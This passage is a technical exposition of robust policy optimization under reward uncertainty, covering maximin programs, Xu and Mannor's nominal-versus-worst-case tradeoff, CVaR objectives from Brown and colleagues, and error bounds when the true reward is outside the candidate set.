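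The margin is positive only if some policy beats the expert under every candidate. In the robot problem, no policy beats another under both candidates, so the program returns the expert's visit counts. In Park and colleagues' one-state example, if the expert always picks the third action, the program returns a policy that picks each of the other two with equal probability, which earns 1 more than the expert under each reward function. Syed and colleagues describe this as insurance against bad experts.

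How much protection a maximin policy gives depends on what the designers know. Syed and colleagues assume nonnegative weights on the basic reward functions, so the designers must already know which features are good and which are bad. Brown and colleagues allow weights of either sign. The opponent can then choose weights that penalise any departure from the expert's feature totals, so the best margin over the expert that the agent can guarantee is 0, which it gets by matching those totals exactly. Brown and colleagues criticise the method because its worst-case reward function may completely contradict the demonstrations. That objection also applies to Syed and colleagues' program, but Brown and colleagues' version also removes the knowledge that allowed the earlier program to beat the expert.

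### Trading the worst case against a best guess

How much caution is sensible depends on the stakes, even when reward functions are equally uncertain. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, and a vacuuming robot, which can usually carry on when it meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

In 2006, Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed to show designers every reasonable compromise instead of choosing one for them. They take a nominal reward function r_0, which is the designers' best guess, and maximise

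λ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_0(s, a) + (1 − λ) t,

where t is the lowest return over the set and λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 this is the maximin program, and at λ = 1 it is the ordinary MDP for the best guess.

A single run of the parametric simplex method solves the program for every λ from 0 to 1. The feasible region doesn't depend on λ, so there is always an optimal solution at a corner, and the method's solution changes only finitely many times. The method starts at the best corner for λ = 0, finds the λ at which a neighbouring corner becomes better, moves there, and repeats until λ = 1. Like the ordinary simplex method, it can take exponentially many moves in theory but works well in practice. Xu and Mannor assume that the rewards in different states vary independently, but the program over visit counts doesn't need that assumption when there is one fixed but unknown reward function.

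If the robot's designers think that B is probably right, the nominal return is 3b. For λ below 2/5 the solution is the maximin policy, with b = 2/5, and above 2/5 it is to leave at once. At exactly 2/5, every policy between the two is equally good. Gradually changing λ therefore makes the solution jump from one extreme to the other. The designers would have better control if they set a minimum guarantee τ and maximised the nominal return subject to t ≥ τ. Between the extremes, lowering the guarantee by one unit raises the nominal return by 1.5 units. With τ = 9/10, for example, b is 0.55 and the nominal return rises from 1.2 to 1.65.

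Xu and Mannor compute an example in which a machine becomes more expensive to run as it ages. The policy that considers only the nominal costs has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst case of 29.28. The policy that considers only the worst case has a nominal cost of 18.76, about 12% higher, and a worst case of 25.68, which the nominal policy exceeds by about 14%. When they drew the costs at random 300 times, the nominal policies had the lowest average cost but did worse on measures that penalise large costs heavily.

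When transitions are uncertain, the best compromise between nominal and worst-case performance can depend on the past. In one counterexample, an agent may reach a state where it chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. If the nominal model could also have led it there, the gamble is better because the nominal 8 counts. If only the worst-case model could have led it there, only the 4 counts, and the agent should take the sure 5. The best action therefore depends on the route to the state, which visit counts for the current states can't express.

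### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Designers who can assign a probability p_k to each candidate have another middle course. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the probability. At α = 0 it is the plain average. Once 1 − α is no larger than the smallest p_k, it is the lowest return. Brown and colleagues maximise a mixture of the average return and the CVaR, and their program is linear:

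maximise λ Σ_k p_k R_k + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σ_k p_k z_k / (1 − α) ]

subject to z_k ≥ σ − R_k and z_k ≥ 0 for every candidate, together with the flow constraints and μ ≥ 0. Here R_k is the return Σ μ(s, a) r_k(s, a), σ is a threshold that the program chooses, and z_k is the amount by which candidate k falls short of it. The randomness is about which reward function is right. The luck of a single run plays no part, since each R_k is already an expectation.

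The simpler measure, value at risk, is the best return that a policy reaches with probability α. Brown and colleagues reject it because optimising it is NP-hard and because it doesn't measure how bad the remaining cases are.

By duality, maximising CVaR alone is the maximin problem with a limited opponent, who may put at most p_k/(1 − α) of the weight on candidate k. In the contaminated Site example, if Z has probability 0.001 and A and B share the rest equally, then at α = 0.99 the weight on Z can't exceed 0.1, well below the 3/8 it had before, and the robot goes back to leaving with probability 1/4. If the loss at Site is 300 per step under Z, the opponent needs a weight of only about 0.01 on Z, so the limit of 0.1 has no effect and the policy is still the maximin one. At α = 0.8 the limit is 0.005, and the robot again leaves with probability 1/4. With CVaR, the designers have to decide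 how large a loss they will risk at a probability of one in a thousand, a decision the maximin program doesn't require.

Brown and colleagues tested the program on a machine with four stages of wear. Doing nothing had a low average cost, but the chance of a very large cost grew as the machine aged. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set α = 0.99, so the CVaR was the average of the worst 20. The policy for λ = 1 never replaced parts. The policy for λ = 0 always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes at the two before it. Policies for values of λ in between had slightly lower average returns than the λ = 1 policy but did much better in the worst cases.

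In their second test, the most cautious policy depended on whether they measured performance relative to the demonstrator or as plain return. A single demonstration on a grid kept to white cells and avoided red ones, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. They sampled 2,000 reward functions that fitted the demonstration, drawing more probable ones more often, and used α = 0.95. With performance measured relative to the demonstrator, the most cautious policy avoided red cells completely. With plain return, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because some of the sampled reward functions penalised white cells nearly as much, which made a long detour the greater risk.

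Their policies had higher average returns and higher CVaR than the expert-relative program and a standard method that ignores risk. This is expected, since their program optimises those two quantities on the same 2,000 samples used for the comparison. The running time, 119 seconds on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states, is stronger evidence that the method is practical. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions by improving the policy in small steps instead of solving a linear program.

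Designers who serve several people, rather than guess at one reward function, can use the same method without assigning probabilities. The weighted sum used by Siddique and colleagues, which gives lower returns larger weights, is called the generalized Gini welfare function. It treats users interchangeably, favours moving reward from a better-off user to a worse-off one, and increases whenever one user gains and nobody loses. The function equals a weighted sum of the averages of the lowest return, the lowest two, the lowest three and so on. Each average is a CVaR with equal probabilities, so the whole objective fits into a linear program with K(K + 1) extra unknowns. It still compares the users' returns directly, so the question of units remains.

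### When the true reward function is missing

All of these guarantees can fail if the true reward function lies outside the convex hull of the candidates. Suppose Site gives a reward of −10 per step and staying gives 0. The robot's maximin policy then has a return of −4, while always staying would have a return of 0.

Leaving the true reward function out of the candidates does limited harm if it is close to some mixture of them. If every entry of its table is within η of the same entry in the mixture, the maximin policy's return is at least the maximin value minus η/(1 − γ), because the discounted visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ). The designers don't need a new policy, since errors of up to η in every entry lower every policy's guaranteed return by the same amount.

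Xu and Mannor object that the quality of a worst-case policy depends heavily on the exact set, which people often choose ad hoc. The designers don't have to state probabilities, but they must classify every reward function as possible or impossible, and the linear program uses no finer distinctions. A set that is too small may leave out the true reward function, and larger omissions are harder to protect against, while a set that is too large may leave no policy with a useful guarantee.

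The bound at least shows how wrong the list of candidate rewards can be before the guaranteed return falls to zero. For the robot, η/(1 − γ) reaches 6/5 at η = 0.6. So if some mixture of A and B never exceeds the true reward by more than 0.6, the robot's expected return can't be negative.
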